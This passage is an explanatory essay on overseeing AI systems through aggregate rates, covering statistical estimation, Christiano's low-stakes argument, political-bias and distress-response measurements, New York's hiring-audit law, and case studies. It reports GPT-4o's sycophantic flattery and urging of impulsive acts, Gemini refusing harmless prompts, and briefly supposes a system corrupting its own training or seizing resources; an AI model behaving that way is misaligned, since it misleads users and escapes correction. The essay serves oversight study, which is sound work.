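Smaller errors take more checks to detect. The overseer would need about 100 checked claims for a good chance of noticing that a shared popular belief had made an 82% accurate judge look 90% accurate. For training a classifier, one group total is about as useful as one label, so adding 100 labels to 10,000 totals would help little. The labels are useful for testing the assumptions that the totals depend on.

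Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human judgments with a checker's verdicts on many more outputs. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives, the estimated failure rate is

*λ* × (checker's rate on unlabelled outputs) + average of (true label − *λ* × checker's verdict) on labelled outputs.

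The second term corrects the checker's bias, so for any fixed *λ* the estimate is right on average even if that bias is large.

Suppose a checker flags 25% of 100,000 claims. Experts judge another 500 claims, chosen at random, and find 30% of them false, while the checker flags 24% of the same 500. With *λ* = 1, the estimated share of false claims is 25% + (30% − 24%) = 31%. If the checker and the experts disagree on 10% of claims, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the experts' judgments alone. Without the checker, the experts would have to judge nearly 1,100 claims to match that precision.

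A weak checker saves far fewer human judgments. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 and human raters chose the same response in 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbots. If each side wins about half the time, setting *λ* = 1 with a checker this weak gives a less precise estimate than the human judgments alone. The best choice of *λ* is about 0.37, which reduces the number of human judgments needed by about 13%.

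Rare failures are also still hard to measure. If one output in 1,000 fails, a random sample of 500 will probably contain no failures, so it can't show whether the checker misses them. The overseer could sample more of the outputs the checker has flagged and adjust for this when calculating the rate. But the missed failures are among the unflagged outputs, and showing that fewer than 0.1% of those fail would again take 3,000 judgments.

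### When a good average is enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Low stakes alignment* that average performance is enough when no small number of decisions matters much. An overseer then cares only about how a system behaves over periods much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain it.

Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of *ρk*√*T*, where *ρ* is the largest loss any one decision can cause, *k* is the delay, measured in decisions, before retraining can take a decision into account, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million decisions is then at most $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most $1 million, or one cent per decision.

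The argument measures each decision by the loss it would cause if the system behaved well from then on. These losses add up to the total loss, so a low average loss per decision means a low total. The overseer doesn't have to anticipate difficult cases, because the system trains on the decisions that arise. When users start asking for something new, performance may drop for a while, but retraining corrects it before much harm is done. A standard theorem guarantees the √*T* growth for simple learning problems. Christiano acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but gives informal reasons to expect something similar.

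The argument fails if a system can do irreversible damage before anyone retrains it, for example by corrupting its own training or seizing resources. A single decision could then lose everything at stake, which makes the limit on total loss meaningless. Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

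He also assumes that a good score is available for each decision during training, and expects that finding one will be the main difficulty. An overseer who has only the average has no such score.

An overseer who relies on spot checks must also be able to tolerate the failures that occur before a check finds one. If the overseer judges a random 3,000 of ten million outputs each day, they see about one in 3,300, so about 3,300 failures will occur on average before they find one, whatever the failure rate. That takes less than a day if one output in 1,000 fails, and about 11 months if one in a million does. That many failures may be acceptable if they are poor film recommendations, but not if they are wrong medication doses.

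## Where do overseers already rely on aggregates, and what has happened?

AI companies now publish rates for their models' behaviour, and New York City requires employers to publish rates for software that screens job applicants. Some of these figures have revealed problems that no one could have found in a single output, but others looked reassuring when something was badly wrong.

### Political bias in pairs of responses

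Suppose one person asks a model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policies and gets three detailed paragraphs, while another asks for the Republican case and gets a few bullet points. The first response may be perfectly good, but the model has favoured one side, which a reader can see only by comparing the two responses.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 such pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two sides got equally helpful treatment, whether the responses acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% and 94% for Anthropic's own two models, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

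A score of 95% doesn't show whether the uneven pairs favour each party equally often or all favour the same one. Refusal rates also don't show which side was refused more often. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time, which would be a sign of bias only if most of the refused requests came from one side. Anthropic also gave every pair equal weight. If each topic had nine pairs, a model that was unfair in every pair on one topic and fair on the rest would score 99.3%.

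The grades came from a model, Claude. When GPT-5 graded the same responses, it agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. High agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models often share errors. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4, and Anthropic found one clear mistake by looking at individual pairs. According to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

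OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored each response for bias from 0 to 1, based on five faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI found that emotionally charged liberal questions made its models' responses more biased than charged conservative ones did. Some of the five faults are visible in a single response, but this difference appears only in the averages.

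OpenAI applied the same grading to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. As OpenAI acknowledges, the figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, a rate of 0.01% across all responses could mean that 10% of the political ones were biased.

Both companies relied on AI graders. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors asked users instead. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Their responses provide a check that doesn't depend on the errors AI graders share, but they don't prove that the models were biased, because people may see a slant in a neutral answer they dislike.

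### Responses to people in distress

If a user is suicidal, an overseer wants that particular response to be safe, so a rate is only a proxy for what the overseer wants. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a GPT-5 update that the company developed with more than 170 clinicians. To measure the change, OpenAI estimated how often responses in real traffic fell short of its guidelines, ran an automated test on difficult conversations, and had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses. The table shows how much the share of undesired responses fell.

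| Subject | Real traffic | Automated test | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated column is calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published. For psychosis and mania, for example, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. The first two columns compare the update with an earlier GPT-5 and the last compares it with GPT-4o, so the experts were not necessarily harsher than the automated grader. Still, someone who saw only the automated results would view the update much more favourably than someone who saw only the expert review.

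The real-traffic figures show how much failures fell, but not how common they still are. A 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The automated test gives remaining failure rates of 3% to 9%, but OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The experts also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, so their rate of disagreement was higher than the remaining failure rates.

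OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and 0.15% of that would be 750,000 people. Such estimates are unreliable because these conversations are so rare that even an accurate detector's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

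Judging each message separately can also miss danger. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time, through subtle signals in otherwise ordinary messages.

### Hiring rates in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The law took effect in July 2023.

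The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, set out the calculation. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that only score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

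A ratio of 0.8 is also the threshold in a much older federal guideline, the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, known as adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). New York's law has no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still meet the audit requirement, though it could face a claim under other discrimination laws.

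These ratios can reveal a pattern that no rejected applicant could see. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, so an auditor who compared only men with women would have missed them.

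The choice of summary matters here too. Gerchick and colleagues cite Wright and colleagues, who had earlier found 13 audit reports in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. That figure is compatible with 53% of audits having a low ratio, though it sounds much better. If each audit has 20 ratios, and each ratio has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits will have at least one low ratio.

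No one has to judge whether the tool chose the right people, so a tool can have a good impact ratio even if it chooses the weakest members of one group. The ratio also may not reflect how an employer uses the tool. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for women is 0.33 at the interview stage.

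The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so it could not measure the tool's effect on real people.

Missing data was the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50% of the most selected group, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.9. Another 50 applicants are of unknown race. If they all belong to the first group and the tool rejects them all, that group's selection rate is 45/150 and the ratio falls to 0.6. If the tool selects them all, the ratio rises to about 1.27.

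Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose some of its official backing. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, moved to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the rule. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. New York's calculation doesn't depend on the outcome, because the city's own rule contains the formula.

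### Checking whether employers comply

The city relied on another aggregate, the number of complaints, to find employers who broke the law. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told a city council committee that her department had not received many complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources to fill that gap (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

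The New York State Comptroller explained the low number differently in a December 2025 audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32 companies.

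Even a working hotline would probably miss many violations, because an applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone how it treated others. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that a structured review is often the only way to detect non-compliance. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law.

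Newer state laws differ from New York's. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Courts there may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

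### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images of people. Three weeks later it paused the feature because some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. In the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

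That is a reasonable goal for a set of images. But when a user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, the request applies to every image. Raghavan explained that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". One result was the racially diverse Nazi soldiers mentioned earlier.

The Google episode shows how a goal that suits some prompts can do harm when a model applies it to others. An overseer who measured only the variety of people across all images would have counted the diverse Nazi soldiers as an improvement. To avoid this, the overseer has to decide which prompts call for variety, but doesn't have to decide who should appear in each image. The episode isn't direct evidence about target rates, because Google didn't say whether it had trained towards particular proportions.

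Raghavan also said the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely. A limit on the rate of offensive images would not have caught this fault, because a refusal produces no image. Google stopped generating images of people and promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

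The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

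Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, which compares two versions by aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new version.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it partly relied on the same kind of judgment as the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then looks like an improvement in a test that measures those ratings. A larger test would have estimated users' approval more precisely without showing whether that approval was warranted.

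OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were not testing for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

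The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal limited the damage but could not undo any impulsive decisions users had already made with the model's encouragement.

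The testers' doubts came from the model's behaviour across many responses. Praise for one good business plan is harmless, but the fault becomes clear when the model praises bad plans too. The testers had spent enough time with the model to sense that something had changed. OpenAI's automated tests could have measured this pattern, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

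OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promising to improve its other tests and A/B experiments. It also committed to treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It said it would give spot checks more weight in the final decision and run an additional trial of some releases with users who volunteered to give direct feedback.
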